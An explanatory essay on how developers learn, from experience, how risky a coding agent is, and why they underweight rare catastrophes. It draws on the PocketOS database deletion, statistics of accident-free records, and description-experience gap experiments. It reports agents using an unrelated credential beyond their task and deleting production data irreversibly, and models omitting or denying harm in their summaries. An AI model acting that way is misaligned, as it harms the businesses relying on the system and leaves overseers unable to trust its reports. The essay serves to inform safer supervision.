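# Why developers who learn a coding agent's risks by experience give too little weight to rare catastrophic actions

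## Supervising a coding agent, and two ways of learning how dangerous it is

A coding agent is an AI system that writes code and also runs commands, edits files and uses other tools on a developer's behalf. Developers must decide how closely to watch it. They mostly learn this by using the agent, and nearly all of that use ends without serious damage. Psychologists have found that people who learn about a risk from experience tend to act as if rare bad outcomes were rarer than they are. For coding agents, the rare event that matters most is a catastrophic action, one that causes very large damage that is hard or impossible to reverse.

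### The PocketOS deletion

PocketOS is a small company whose software handles reservations, payments, customer records and vehicle tracking for car-rental businesses. On 24 April 2026 (the date given in Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'*), the coding agent Cursor, running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the company's production database, the live one that those businesses depended on.

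Crane, the company's founder, gives the fullest account of the deletion in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, which he posted the next day. The agent was working on a routine task in PocketOS's staging environment, a test copy where developers try out changes before customers see them. It ran into a mismatch in its login credentials, then searched for an API token, a string of characters that lets a program act on an account. It found one in a file unrelated to the task. Crane had created that token to add and remove web domains at Railway, the company that hosted PocketOS's data. The agent used it to send Railway a single request, which took nine seconds and deleted a storage volume that held the production data.

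Crane and Railway disagree about the token. Crane writes that every Railway token gives full control of the account, and that nothing warned him of this. Railway's Abdelwahab, in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, replies that narrower tokens existed, but concedes that the easiest way to create a token gave it more access than the work required. Both agree that Railway's API, the channel through which programs send it requests, deleted the volume at once and offered no undo. A person deleting the same volume from Railway's dashboard would have had 48 hours to change their mind. Railway has since given the API the same delay.

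The backups appeared to have been deleted too. Crane restored a three-month-old copy and spent Saturday helping rental firms rebuild their bookings from payment records, calendars and emails while customers waited at the counter for cars. The outage lasted more than 30 hours, according to *An AI agent deleted a company’s entire database in 9 seconds* (Farrant, 2026). By Monday Railway had recovered the data. Abdelwahab explains that the deletion had made the backups look unavailable, and that Railway keeps offsite copies in any case. Railway's chief executive and Crane both told ABC News that the restoration took 30 minutes once they were in direct contact (Leib, 2026, *'Rogue' AI agent went haywire at tech company*). The case is a borderline example of a catastrophic action because the loss turned out to be reversible, but Crane could not reverse it himself, and for more than a day nobody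 could tell him whether anyone could.

Crane had given the agent written safety rules. When he asked it afterwards for an explanation, the agent quoted a rule against destructive commands in git, the tool developers use to track versions of code, and wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging. Many news reports treated this as a confession. Live Science points out that a model generates such text from patterns in its training data and the conversation, so it is weak evidence of what led to the deletion. Read literally, the quoted rule did not cover the deletion, because a request to Railway's API is not a git command. Crane does not say in his post which approval setting was on. ICAEW, the accountancy institute, reports that he was monitoring the agent at the time and could do nothing about it, but his post does not mention this.

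### The ways of supervising an agent

A coding agent works in a loop. The developer states a task, and the model proposes an action, such as opening a file or running a command. The surrounding software carries out the action and returns the result to the model, which then proposes the next action. One task may take dozens of rounds. Supervision means adding a check somewhere in that loop or limiting what the agent can access. Claude Code and Codex show the range of these controls. Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* describes the settings for Claude Code, and OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* covers Codex.

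| Option | How it works | What it costs the developer |
|---|---|---|
| Approve each action | In Claude Code's Manual mode the agent reads files freely but asks before most edits, commands and network access | An interruption every few steps |
| Approve a plan | The agent explores the code and writes a proposal; it edits nothing until the developer accepts | One longer read near the start |
| Set standing rules | The developer lists commands that always run, always need approval, or never run | Writing the lists and keeping them current |
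| Confine the agent to a sandbox | The operating system limits what the agent can reach; by default Codex can write only in the project's workspace and has no network access | Setup, and a request whenever the work needs something outside |
| Let a second model check | In Claude Code's auto mode another model reviews riskier actions and blocks some of them | Little, apart from sorting out wrong blocks |
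| Let the agent act freely | The software drops nearly all prompts and checks | Nothing, until something goes wrong |

A permission prompt is a request that the developer approve one action before the agent takes it. The last two rows are forms of auto-approval, in which the agent acts without asking the developer first. Anthropic now starts interactive Claude Code sessions in auto mode unless the user or organisation has chosen otherwise, so a developer who never changes the settings is normally using auto-approval. Anthropic cautions that auto mode "does not guarantee safety", and recommends the unrestricted mode only inside isolated containers and virtual machines, where the agent can do little damage. OpenAI marks its equivalent "not recommended".

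People combine these options, which protect against different things. A prompt depends on someone noticing the danger, while a sandbox works even if nobody does. Under Codex's defaults, the request that destroyed PocketOS's data would have needed approval because it went over the network. The developer would then have seen a command containing "volumeDelete" and an alphanumeric identifier, but nothing showing that the volume was the live one.

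Approving a plan would probably have helped less. The agent improvised the deletion when it met an obstacle halfway through the task, and a plan written at the start is unlikely to have mentioned it. Plan modes can also have bugs. Crane cites a case from December 2025 in which an agent deleted files despite instructions to halt, and a member of Cursor's team then acknowledged a critical bug in how Cursor enforced its plan mode.

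How much protection a standing rule gives depends a lot on whether software enforces it or the model merely reads it. Crane's rules were only instructions for the model to read, and he concluded that such instructions are "advisory, not enforcing". Anthropic similarly recommends a deny rule, which blocks a command in every mode, when a developer needs a hard guarantee, because a boundary stated in conversation can disappear when the software condenses a long session. But a deny rule blocks only what its author thought of, so one that forbids destructive git commands would not have stopped the request to Railway.

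### A small certain cost against a rare large loss

Supervision takes some time on every task, and that cost is certain. In return the developer gets protection against a loss that, on almost any given task, was not going to happen. Expected value puts the two on one scale: multiply each possible outcome by its probability and add the results. Suppose, with invented figures, that watching a task takes five minutes, and that one unwatched task in 10,000 ends in a catastrophic action costing 2,000 hours of work, which is 120,000 minutes. Then:

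expected loss per unwatched task = (1/10,000 × 120,000) + (9,999/10,000 × 0) = 12 minutes

The expected loss of twelve minutes exceeds the five minutes spent watching, so watching is worthwhile if the developer catches the bad action. A developer who would catch it only one time in three saves four minutes of expected loss for five minutes of work, and would do better to use the time for something else. A developer who would always catch it breaks even when the probability of the bad action is 5/120,000, or one in 24,000.

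Developers learn little from daily work about which side of that line an agent is on. At ten tasks a day, an event with a probability of one in 10,000 per task happens about once in 1,000 working days. An ordinary month would look the same if the probability were one in 50,000 and watching were a waste of time.

The sum also simplifies the real decision. It counts a loss of 120,000 minutes as exactly 120,000 times as bad as a loss of one minute, though a small company might not survive the larger loss. It leaves out who bears the loss, too. At PocketOS, much of the damage fell on rental firms that had no say in how anyone supervised the agent. A developer who counts only their own time will supervise less than those firms would want.

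### Description and experience

To do this arithmetic, a developer needs the probability, and there are two ways to estimate it. Consider people deciding whether to back up a laptop. Some have read that, say, two disks in a hundred fail each year. They make a decision from description, because someone has told them the possible outcomes and their probabilities. Others have seen no such figure but have used laptops for six years without losing a file. They make a decision from experience, because they know the outcomes only from encountering them one at a time. If the first group backs up more often than the second, even though their disks are equally likely to fail, the difference is a description-experience gap. Psychologists have measured such gaps in many experiments.

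Developers who use coding agents are mostly in the second group's position. They can read about the danger, but usually without numbers. Anthropic's caution about auto mode gives no probability, and neither does the "Elevated Risk" label that OpenAI attaches to full access. Crane's post, which drew more than 6.8 million views according to Leib, describes one outcome in detail but doesn't indicate how many similar tasks ended well. Meanwhile, developers see another outcome first-hand with every finished task, and nearly all of these outcomes are good.

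### Underweighting

Underweighting means choosing as if a rare event were less probable than it is, whatever probability the person would state if asked. In the invented example, a developer who would catch every bad action might correctly believe that one unwatched task in 10,000 ends in catastrophe, yet switch on auto-approval to save the five minutes. That choice makes sense only if the probability is below one in 24,000, so she has underweighted the event. Telling her the true probability would not help, because she already knows it. A colleague who believes the figure is one in a million and makes the same choice also underweights the event, but he might change his mind on hearing the true figure.

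Auto-approval by itself is therefore not evidence of underweighting. It is sensible for a developer whose agent works in a container with nothing valuable in it, and it may also be sensible for one who knows that after dozens of prompts in a day they would approve anything. To show that someone underweights a rare event, a researcher has to know its true probability, the size of the loss, how much time and attention watching takes, and how much watching would catch. An experimenter sets all of these in a laboratory, but they are mostly unknown for coding agents at work, so it is hard to say how much of what developers do is underweighting and how much is a reasonable dislike of interruptions.

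### Calibrated trust

Calibrated trust is trust that matches how reliable a system is for the task and the stakes. Crane trusted his agent too much. He was running what he regarded as the best model on the market, with explicit safety rules, in a product whose maker advertised guardrails against destroying production systems. "I thought we were protected," he told ABC News. He also said he would keep using AI every day, which is consistent because an agent can be well worth using and still need tighter restrictions.

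Developers can also trust an agent too little. A developer who insists on approving every change to a throwaway prototype, or who goes back to writing routine tests by hand after one bad afternoon, loses hours preventing mistakes that a single undo would fix. Advice that only encourages more caution will make these developers worse off.

The right level of supervision also varies from task to task with the same agent, and a task's name can be misleading. Work in a staging environment looks low-stakes, and supervising an agent lightly there is normally reasonable. At PocketOS, a token in an unrelated file gave the agent working on a staging task access to the live data. The stakes depended on everything the agent could reach, and Crane did not know how much that was.

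## What a record without accidents can and cannot show

A developer who has used a coding agent for a year without an accident has learned something about how dangerous it is. Probability theory gives a way to measure how much she has learned, and so a standard for judging her choices. If she relaxes her supervision only as far as the record justifies, she has reasoned correctly, even if the agent deletes her database the following week.

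### The chance of a clean record

Call one stretch of work with the agent a session, and let p be the probability that a session ends in a catastrophic action. Suppose that p is the same every time and that sessions are independent, meaning that the outcome of one does not change the odds for the next. Then the chances of getting through each session safely multiply:

chance of no accident in n sessions = (1 − p)^n

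If one in 2,000 unsupervised sessions causes a catastrophe that loses the developer 400 hours of work, the expected loss is 12 minutes a session, as in the earlier example. But if supervision takes five minutes a session, and we assume for simplicity that it prevents every catastrophe, it now breaks even at a catastrophe rate of one in 4,800 sessions.

A developer who runs three sessions each working day reaches 750 in about a year. The chance of getting through all of them without a catastrophe is (1,999/2,000)^750, or about 69%. So most developers who never supervised the agent would finish the year with no accidents and 62.5 hours saved. But a thousand developers who never supervised it would run 750,000 sessions and have an average of 375 catastrophes, which would lose them 150,000 hours, compared with the 62,500 they saved by not supervising.

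### The rule of three

To find which values of p a clean record excludes, statisticians solve for the p at which n clean sessions in a row would have only a 5% chance, so that (1 − p)^n = 0.05. Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so p ≈ 3/n.

Under the rule of three, if an event has not occurred in n trials, the upper 95% confidence bound on its probability is about 3/n. Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems*, cite two sources for the rule, a 1981 note by Louis and a 1983 article by Hanley and Lippman-Hand, *If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?* Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended it to surgeons who were reporting series of keyhole operations without a single death. They gave the rule for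 series of more than 30 patients.

For the developer with 750 clean sessions, the bound is 3/750, or one in 250. Her record is evidence against any higher rate, but the assumed true rate is eight times lower. She would need about 6,000 clean sessions, or eight years of work, to rule out a rate of one in 2,000. To show that supervision is not worth five minutes, she would have to rule out a rate of one in 4,800, which would take 14,400 clean sessions, or about nineteen years.

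The bound is a poor estimate of the risk. If she put one in 250 into the calculation, she would get an expected loss of 96 minutes a session and might give up on the coding agent. Winkler and colleagues discuss a similar case from radiology. An established contrast agent causes a serious reaction in about 15 of every 10,000 patients, and a new one has caused none in its first 167. The observed frequency for the new one is zero and the rule of three gives an upper bound of 1.8%, twelve times the known risk of the old one, but neither figure is a sensible guess at the new one's risk.

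### What the developer believed beforehand

A sensible guess at p needs a starting belief, which Bayesian statisticians call a prior. In the simplest case, a developer thinks it equally likely that her agent causes a catastrophe in one of 2,000 sessions or in one of 20,000. The chance of a year without a catastrophe is 69% at the higher risk and 96% at the lower one. A clean year is thus 1.4 times as likely at the lower risk, so her confidence that her agent has the lower risk should rise only from 50% to about 58%, even though the two risks differ by a factor of ten.

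Real uncertainty covers a range of rates. A common way to express it is to use a beta distribution with parameters a and b as the prior. Winkler and colleagues explain that this prior is equivalent to having already seen a events in a + b trials. After n further trials without an event, the estimated probability is a/(a + b + n). The table applies this formula to the assumed example with three different priors.

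| Starting belief about the rate | Equivalent to having seen | Estimate after 750 clean sessions | Expected loss per unsupervised session |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any rate from 0 to 100% is equally likely | 1 catastrophe in 2 sessions | 1 in 752 | 32 minutes |
| About 1 in 2,000, firmly held | 1 catastrophe in 2,000 sessions | 1 in 2,750 | 8.7 minutes |
| About 1 in 2,000, loosely held | 0.1 catastrophes in 200 sessions | 1 in 9,500 | 2.5 minutes |

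Two developers can therefore start with the same average estimate, both go a year without an accident, and correctly reach opposite decisions. The one with the firm belief should keep supervising, while the one with the loose belief can stop. The radiology result depends just as much on the starting belief. When Winkler and colleagues started from a loosely held belief centred on the old contrast agent's risk, the 95% bound fell from 1.8% to 0.11%, and the best estimate was 0.022%.

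Under the loosely held belief, most working arrangements are almost perfectly safe and a few are very dangerous. A clean record then suggests that an arrangement is safe, because a dangerous one would probably have caused an accident early on. This inference holds only while the arrangement stays the same.

### Why a working record is weaker than the formula suggests

Experiments based on real incidents suggest that coding agents fit that description fairly well. *Replication of Agentic Security Events* (Wang, Alam and colleagues, 2026) rebuilt 96 reported incidents offline, nearly all with a matched version that lacked the hazard that reportedly caused the incident. Five current models caused harm in 18% to 33% of sessions with the hazard and in at most 1% without it. Differences between the rebuilt incidents explained 75% of the variation in harm rates, and differences between models explained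 only 2%.

One rebuild copies a July 2025 incident in which Replit's coding agent deleted a customer's production database. The agent has to fix a bug, and would normally check the fix by running the project's tests. The models wiped the production database in about half of the sessions where the tests used it, and in none of the 15 sessions where the tests used a temporary database. Wang and colleagues also ran Codex and Claude Code on the hazardous version three times each, with approval prompts switched off, and neither deleted the data. But three clean runs exclude only harm rates above 63%.

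The researchers put a hazard in every incident they rebuilt, so these rates do not measure how common such hazards are. They do show why counting each session as an independent test is misleading. Suppose the developer's 750 sessions came from 15 projects, and the risk depends on whether a project contains a hazard. Twenty clean sessions on one task would be strong evidence about that task, because with an 18% harm rate the chance of 20 clean sessions would be only 2%. But she has 15 observations rather than 750 for judging the next project, and they leave open the possibility that up to 18% of projects are hazardous.

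Software engineers faced this problem long before coding agents existed. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, review evidence that software failures cluster, for instance because a program keeps receiving inputs of a kind it cannot handle, or because one failure corrupts its internal state and makes the next more likely. They show that treating test results as independent is sometimes harmless but can make an assessor far too confident. In some of their scenarios, a perfect record justifies less confidence than one with a few failures. One possible explanation is that a system whose failures cluster can also produce a long run of successes between clusters.

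The formula also assumes that p stays constant, but vendors replace models every few months, and sometimes the model changes without the user choosing it. Tom's Hardware's *Claude nukes a developer's 700 GB home directory while testing deletion safeguards* describes an incident in which Anthropic's safety software switched the session to an older model before the deletion. The switch may have contributed to the deletion.

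The value of an old safety record after a change depends on how the new conditions compare with the old. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026), in *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, worked this out for a self-driving car that has driven safely through the winter and now faces the summer. They argue that engineers tend either to reuse the whole record or to throw it away, and that both are wrong. In their example, an assessor who is 90% confident that summer is no more dangerous than winter can count 1,000 clean winter scenarios as only about 120 clean summer ones. That ratio depends on their assumptions and does not carry over to coding agents, but the example shows how much less a record can be worth after a change, even when the new conditions seem no more dangerous.

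Developers often make the conditions riskier over time. As their trust grows, they may give the agent larger tasks and more credentials, and approve its actions with less attention. They are then using a clean record from small, closely watched tasks to decide whether to trust the agent with large, unwatched ones. If a developer rejected a few dangerous commands along the way, the clean record is also partly due to her own vigilance.

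Some accidents may be missing from the record. In the replications by Wang and colleagues, Gemini 3.5 Flash omitted or denied the harm in its final message in 77 of 136 harmful sessions, and GPT-5.6-luna did so in 18 of 49. A developer who reads only the agent's summary could count some of those sessions as successes. A count of successes and failures also doesn't show which kind of failure occurred. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, studied a monitor that can fail by braking needlessly or by missing a danger. When the log did not record which of the two had happened, even deliberately cautious uses of it could lead to dangerously optimistic conclusions.

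### When relaxing is reasonable

A newer model can also make an agent safer than its history suggests. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a simulation that reran 54,218 of the company's own past coding tasks with two models. An automated monitor flagged severe misbehaviour, such as deleting cloud data without asking, 73 times for the older GPT-5.6 Sol and 34 times for the newer GPT-6 Astra. Wang and colleagues found that older or weaker models reproduced 23 incidents that none of their five main models had reproduced. A developer may therefore be right to give little weight to a failure from an earlier generation of models.

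But an overall improvement can hide a particular weakness. The monitor flagged Astra more often than Sol for searching for credentials, and the PocketOS deletion began with such a search. A developer who dismisses old failures because the model has changed, but still gives full weight to old clean sessions, is being inconsistent unless she has a separate reason to think the new model is at least as safe for her work.

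A clean record can also support trust in stages. *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (2014) gives the example of the Airbus A320, whose fleet had by then made more than 62 million flights. Flight tests before certification might provide only about 1,000 flights, far too few to establish safety over the aircraft type's lifetime. But regulators initially need confidence only in the first six months or so, when few aircraft are in service. If those months pass without an accident, they provide evidence for the next six.

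A developer can reason in the same way. If she starts by assuming that every accident rate is equally likely, then after n clean sessions the chance that her next m sessions are also clean is (n + 1)/(n + m + 1). After 750 clean sessions, the chance is 94% for the next 50 but only 50% for the next 750. If the work stays similar, her record supports a decision about the coming weeks much better than a decision to stop supervising for good.

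### Seeing too little and giving too little weight

A developer can act as if catastrophes were rarer than they are for two reasons. The first is sampling error, the difference between how often an event occurred in the cases a person has seen and its true probability. Of the thousand developers in the assumed example, about 687 have seen no catastrophe in 750 sessions, so the rate they observed is below the true one. The other 313 have seen at least one, so the rate they observed is above it. These errors cancel out in the average over all thousand, but more than two-thirds of the developers have still seen too few catastrophes. If those 687 become less cautious only as far as their records and reasonable starting beliefs justify, they are reasoning soundly from incomplete evidence.

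The second reason is that people use the evidence they already have in a biased way. A developer may have had three catastrophes in 6,000 comparable sessions, a rate of one in 2,000. She remembers all three, and nothing about the agent or her work has changed. If she now stops supervising to save five minutes a session, she is acting as if the rate were below one in 4,800.

More evidence reduces sampling error. A company that pooled the sessions of a thousand developers would discover a rate of one in 2,000 within days. Incident databases pool accidents more widely, but calculating a rate also requires a count of the sessions that went well. The developer with three catastrophes would learn nothing new from such figures.

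She makes the same choice as someone who has never seen an accident, so we cannot tell the two errors apart by counting the people who take the risk. A well-known experiment from 2004 has the same problem, because many participants had drawn samples in which the rare event appeared less often than its probability implies, or not at all. Researchers can remove this sampling error by making sure that everyone sees the event exactly as often as they should. If people still choose as if it were rarer, missing evidence cannot explain their choices.

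## Experiments on choices made from experience

Psychologists use gambles for small sums of money to study how people learn from experience, because the experimenter can set the true probability, the size of the loss and the information each person gets. A typical participant sees two unlabelled buttons on a screen. One might always pay $3, while the other pays $4 with a probability of 80% and otherwise nothing. The participant can learn this only by pressing the buttons.

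### Three laboratory designs

Wulff, Mergenthaler-Canseco and Hertwig (2018), in *A Meta-Analytic Review of Two Modes of Learning and the Description-Experience Gap*, distinguish three versions of the task:

- **Free sampling:** participants press either button as often as they like without winning or losing anything. When they feel they know enough, they choose one button for a single draw that counts.
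- **Repeated choice with partial feedback:** every press counts towards the participant's earnings, and the screen shows only what the chosen button paid.
- **Repeated choice with full feedback:** every press counts, and the screen also shows what the other button would have paid.

Daily work with a coding agent is closest to experiments with partial feedback. Every task has real consequences and teaches the developer something, but she doesn't see everything that would have happened if she had chosen differently. If she rejects a suspicious command, she usually doesn't find out whether it would have done harm. The match is not exact, because a developer who watches a whole task and finds nothing to reject can conclude that the task would also have gone well if she hadn't watched.

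Most of the research in this section used free sampling, which lets people discover a rare loss without suffering it. Developers cannot do that on live systems, but the design seems to matter less than one might expect. In *Beware of black swans*, De Palma, Abdellaoui and colleagues (2014) report that people give rare events too little weight in all three designs and that the patterns of choice are similar. In a preliminary comparison, Wulff and colleagues also found gaps of similar size under free sampling and partial feedback when one of the two options was safe.

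### A sure loss of 3 or a 10% chance of losing 32

Hertwig, Barron and colleagues (2004) report the best-known free-sampling experiment in *Decisions From Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice*. They recruited 100 students at the Technion in Haifa, Israel. Half read a description of each gamble, and the other half learned about the same gambles by sampling. Each student worked on three of six problems, so 25 people in each group answered each problem. The experiment paid students $4.50 for taking part, plus two cents per point.

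| Option with the better average | Alternative | Rare event | Chose the better average, from description | Chose the better average, from experience |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% chance of winning 4 | Win 3 for sure | Winning nothing (20%) | 36% | 88% |
| 20% chance of winning 4 | 25% chance of winning 3 | Winning 4 (20%) | 64% | 44% |
| Lose 3 for sure | 10% chance of losing 32 | Losing 32 (10%) | 64% | 28% |
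| Lose 3 for sure | 80% chance of losing 4 | Losing nothing (20%) | 28% | 56% |
| 10% chance of winning 32 | Win 3 for sure | Winning 32 (10%) | 48% | 20% |
| 2.5% chance of winning 32 | 25% chance of winning 3 | Winning 32 (2.5%) | 64% | 12% |

The two groups differed by 36 percentage points on average. In every problem, the difference was in the direction expected if people who sample give the rare event less weight than people who read about it. The difference was small enough to be chance in only one problem, the choice between winning 4 and winning 3 with similar probabilities.

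The choice between losing 3 points for sure and a 10% chance of losing 32 has the same structure as the choice of whether to supervise an agent. The sure loss corresponds to the minutes spent watching the agent, and the gamble to leaving it alone. The gamble loses 3.2 points on average, so the sure loss is slightly better. Of the students who read the description, 64% chose the sure loss, compared with only 28% (7 of 25) of those who learned by sampling outcomes.

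Their samples explain much of this. Twelve of the 25 had seen the loss less often than its one-in-ten probability implied, and all twelve gambled. Of the other 13, who had seen it at least as often as implied, six gambled and seven paid. The share who paid in this group was 54%, compared with 64% in the description group, but with only 13 people the difference could easily be chance.

The median participant drew only 15 times per problem, about seven times from each option. On average across the problems, 78% of participants saw the rare event less often than its probability implied, for the same reason that most developers in the earlier example finish a year without an accident. One problem offered a 10% chance of winning 32, and 18 of the 25 students who faced it never saw that prize.

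Those 18 did not know they could win 32, because the experimenters had not told the sampling group which outcomes were possible. But most developers have at least heard that an agent can delete a database. That difference probably matters, since de Palma and colleagues report that telling people all the possible outcomes reduces underweighting in free sampling, though perhaps not under full feedback.

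A wrong choice also made little difference, since students who gambled instead of accepting the sure loss of 3 points lost only 0.2 points more on average, which is less than half a cent. The experiment therefore shows which way experience influences a close decision, but not that the same students would have gambled against a 10% chance of losing 320. The decision in the earlier example isn't close, because leaving the agent unsupervised loses more than twice as much on average as supervising it.

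### The size of the gap across many studies

Wulff and colleagues collected the raw data from 80 free-sampling data sets, with more than 70,000 choices by more than 6,000 people. Many of the data sets had a matching description group. On the measure used in 2004, choices from description and choices from experience differed by 9.7 percentage points on average, and the difference was in the expected direction in 21 of 33 data sets. A second measure compares people's choices with the predictions of prospect theory, the leading account of how people choose between described gambles. The gap on that measure was 13.4 percentage points, and it appeared in 29 of 35 data sets.

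The average gap differed greatly between types of problem. It was about 20 points when people chose between a safe option and a risky one, but about 7.5 when both options were risky. The 36-point gap in the 2004 experiment was therefore unusually high even for problems with a safe option. In such problems, the gap also grew as the rare event became rarer.

The figure that applies to supervision depends on how well the supervision works. If watching an agent takes five minutes and catches every dangerous command, it is a safe option, and the gap is about 20 points. But a developer who would miss a third of those commands is choosing between two risky options, since a catastrophe can happen either way. Wulff and colleagues suggest that the gap is smaller in such cases partly because both options contain rare events, so the effects of underweighting can cancel out.

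The pooled data also confirm that people draw few samples before they choose. The median was 20 draws, or 14 when one of the options was safe. In 36% of the trials, at least one possible outcome never appeared. People sampled more when they could lose money, but by fewer than two draws.

### What remains without sampling error

Researchers have tried several ways of giving both groups the same information. Some had participants draw 100 times. Others removed sampling error by having participants draw without replacement from a fixed set, so that everyone saw the rare event exactly as often as its probability implied. Others gave each person in the description group the frequencies that someone in the experience group had seen. Wulff and colleagues list eleven results from such studies. The gap between the groups ranged from 3.5 to 26.1 percentage points, with a weighted average of 14.8. Two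 experiments that used drawing without replacement still found gaps of 18.7 and 22.7 points.

Wulff and colleagues call sampling error the largest cause of the gap, but they don't calculate its share. A crude comparison of 14.8 points with the usual 20 for problems with a safe option would put that share at only about a quarter, but the comparison is unreliable because the methods have side effects. For example, if a participant never drew the 32, her partner in the description group has to choose between nothing for sure and 3 for sure. Both will take the 3, which shrinks the measured gap for a reason unrelated to how people weight rare events.

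Wulff and colleagues avoided these side effects by searching the pooled data for trials in which the observed frequency happened to fall within a tenth of the true probability. Six problems had enough such trials to analyse, and five of them still showed a gap in the usual direction, so missing evidence does not fully explain the gap.

The rest of the gap between the two groups could appear even if people who learn from experience weight rare events correctly, because people who learn from descriptions may overweight them. According to prospect theory, people who read that an event has a small probability tend to choose as if it were more probable than it is. This helps to explain why the same person may buy both insurance and lottery tickets.

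Studies that directly estimated how people weight rare events they have experienced have reached conflicting results. Wulff and colleagues tabulate 32 such analyses, most of which measured the weights against the frequencies people saw. Twelve found underweighting and 17 found overweighting, although in three of the 17 the overweighting was weaker than in choices from description. One found roughly correct weights and two were inconclusive. People who sample may be averaging the outcomes they see instead of weighting probabilities. The option with the better sample average received 66% of choices when every possible outcome had appeared in the sample, and 89% when one had not. Someone who averages what she has seen will ignore a catastrophe she hasn't experienced, but will give about the right weight to one she has experienced as often as expected.

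### Competing explanations

Cubitt, Kopsacheilis and Starmer (2022), in *An inquiry into the nature and causes of the Description-Experience gap*, compared four possible causes in one experiment with 198 people. Participants valued gambles based on decks of cards in two colours, where the colour determined the prize. One group read the percentages. The other four groups turned over cards, under conditions that differed by one feature at a time:

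- One group saw all 40 cards, knew that this was the whole deck, and had a record of the cards on screen while choosing. It had the same information as the description group in a different form.
- Another saw the same cards without the record, which tested the effect of memory.
- Another had the record but did not know that it had seen the whole deck, which tested whether people dislike uncertainty about the probabilities themselves.
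- The last group worked under the same uncertainty but saw only 18 cards, so the frequencies it observed could not match the true ones.

The overall gap was 9.35 percentage points, close to the average in the pooled data. Samples in which the rare event appeared too seldom were the only cause that had a statistically significant effect by itself. The other changes each moved choices in the same direction, but with about 40 people per group, the experiment could have missed modest effects. Cubitt and colleagues then estimated the weights people gave to rare events. People who had seen accurate samples generally overweighted rare events, as the description group did. The researchers also found some signs that people gave rare prizes less weight when they had no record to look at.

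On this account, developers would act as if catastrophes were rarer than they are mainly because most have seen too few, and a developer with an accurate record might even be too cautious. That is a lot to infer from these gambles, which all offered gains of up to £16, so the worst outcome was missing a prize. Participants also chose within minutes of turning over the cards, whereas a developer's last serious failure may have happened a year ago.

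Klingebiel and Zhu (2022), in *Sample decisions with description and experience*, raise a different objection. Even when the frequency in a sample equals the stated probability, the two groups do not have the same information, because a sample leaves doubt about the true rate. Suppose someone draws ten times from the gamble in the 2004 experiment and loses 32 points once. Gambling is better on average than a sure loss of 3 points only if the probability of losing 32 is below 3/32, or about 9.4%. Someone told that the probability is exactly 10% can be certain that the sure loss is better on average, but someone who only drew the sample cannot. If she starts by assuming that every rate is equally likely, her belief after the ten draws follows a beta distribution with parameters 2 and 10, which leaves a 28% chance that the true rate is below 9.4%.

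To measure the effect of this doubt, Klingebiel and Zhu added a third group to the usual two. Its members read a record of someone else's draws, so they had to infer the probability but did not experience the sampling. In two experiments, with 214 students and 299 online workers, about a third of the gap came from having to infer the probability. The rest came from experiencing the draws, though this part was not statistically significant in a comparison of the odds. People who had only samples also responded more strongly to how conclusive the evidence was, and more often picked the option that was better on average. Klingebiel and Zhu conclude that apparent underweighting need not be a bias.

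Their argument explains why people with samples hesitate, but it doesn't always justify the gamble. Under the same starting assumption, if one draw in ten was a loss, the best estimate of the probability of a loss is 2/12, or about 17%. The gamble loses 5.3 points on average, so accepting the sure loss of 3 points is clearly better. Klingebiel and Zhu's main analysis also excluded every sample in which one of the outcomes had not appeared. Their results therefore apply to the minority of developers who have already had a catastrophe.

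The gap may also depend on whether people learn about both options in the same way. In *Is There a Description–Experience Gap in Choices*, Tiede, Gaissmaier and Pachur (2025) had some participants choose between a gamble they read about and one they sampled. A developer faces a similar choice when she compares an agent she has used for a year with a new one whose failure rate she has only read about. In the first experiment, the choices of the 219 students analysed were consistent with overweighting the rare event 51% of the time when it belonged to the described gamble and 53% when it belonged to the sampled one. The difference was not significant, and people did not clearly favour either kind of gamble. The researchers think participants converted both gambles into a common form to compare them.

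In the same experiment, the gap reversed among people who only read descriptions of the options or only sampled them. Choices were consistent with overweighting rare events 55% of the time from experience and 49% of the time from description. Tiede and colleagues attribute the reversal to heavier sampling than in earlier studies and to a set of problems in which both options were usually risky. The second explanation fits the pooled data, where the gap was much smaller for such problems. Because few of the problems had a safe option, the results provide little evidence about choices between a small certain loss and a rare large one.

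Two further explanations concern how people process outcomes. De Palma and colleagues describe participants who alternate between the options and count which one wins more rounds, ignoring the size of each win. A developer who compared tasks this way would find that leaving the agent alone saves five minutes over watching it nearly every time, and would count a deleted database as a single loss. The other explanation is that people experience outcomes one by one. In an experiment that de Palma and colleagues summarise, people read about a bet that paid $150 if a twelve-sided die landed on 1 or 2. When the description listed the payment for each of the twelve faces separately, people chose much as they do from experience.

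### How far the results extend to coding agents

Hertwig and colleagues introduce their experiment with the example of a vaccine that causes seizures in about one child in 14,000, a side effect that few doctors have seen. But the rarest event in the experiment had a probability of 2.5%, which is 350 times as high. They counted any event with a probability of 20% or less as rare, a threshold they call somewhat arbitrary. Cubitt and colleagues also went no lower than 2.5%. The rarest event in the problems that de Palma and colleagues use to illustrate the gap has a probability of 1%, and it is a gain. Nobody knows the true rate of catastrophic actions by coding agents, but for most work it is probably far lower than any of these probabilities. At the assumed rate of one in 2,000 sessions, a 1% event would be twenty times as common as a catastrophic action.

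This difference has little effect on sampling error, which depends mainly on the probability of the event multiplied by the number of observations. Someone who draws 15 times from a gamble with a 2.5% event can expect to see the event 0.375 times, and has a 68% chance of never seeing it. The developer with 750 sessions a year can also expect 0.375 catastrophes, so her chance of a clean record was similar, at 69%. After a year of work with the agent, she is about as likely to have missed the event as the participant is after a few minutes of pressing buttons. This part of the laboratory result follows from arithmetic and applies to agents as long as sessions are comparable and independent.

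How people weight an event they know about depends on psychology, so arithmetic can't show how they would weight a much rarer one. The trend in the pooled data suggests that the gap is larger for rarer events, but the data cover probabilities many times higher than those that matter for agents.

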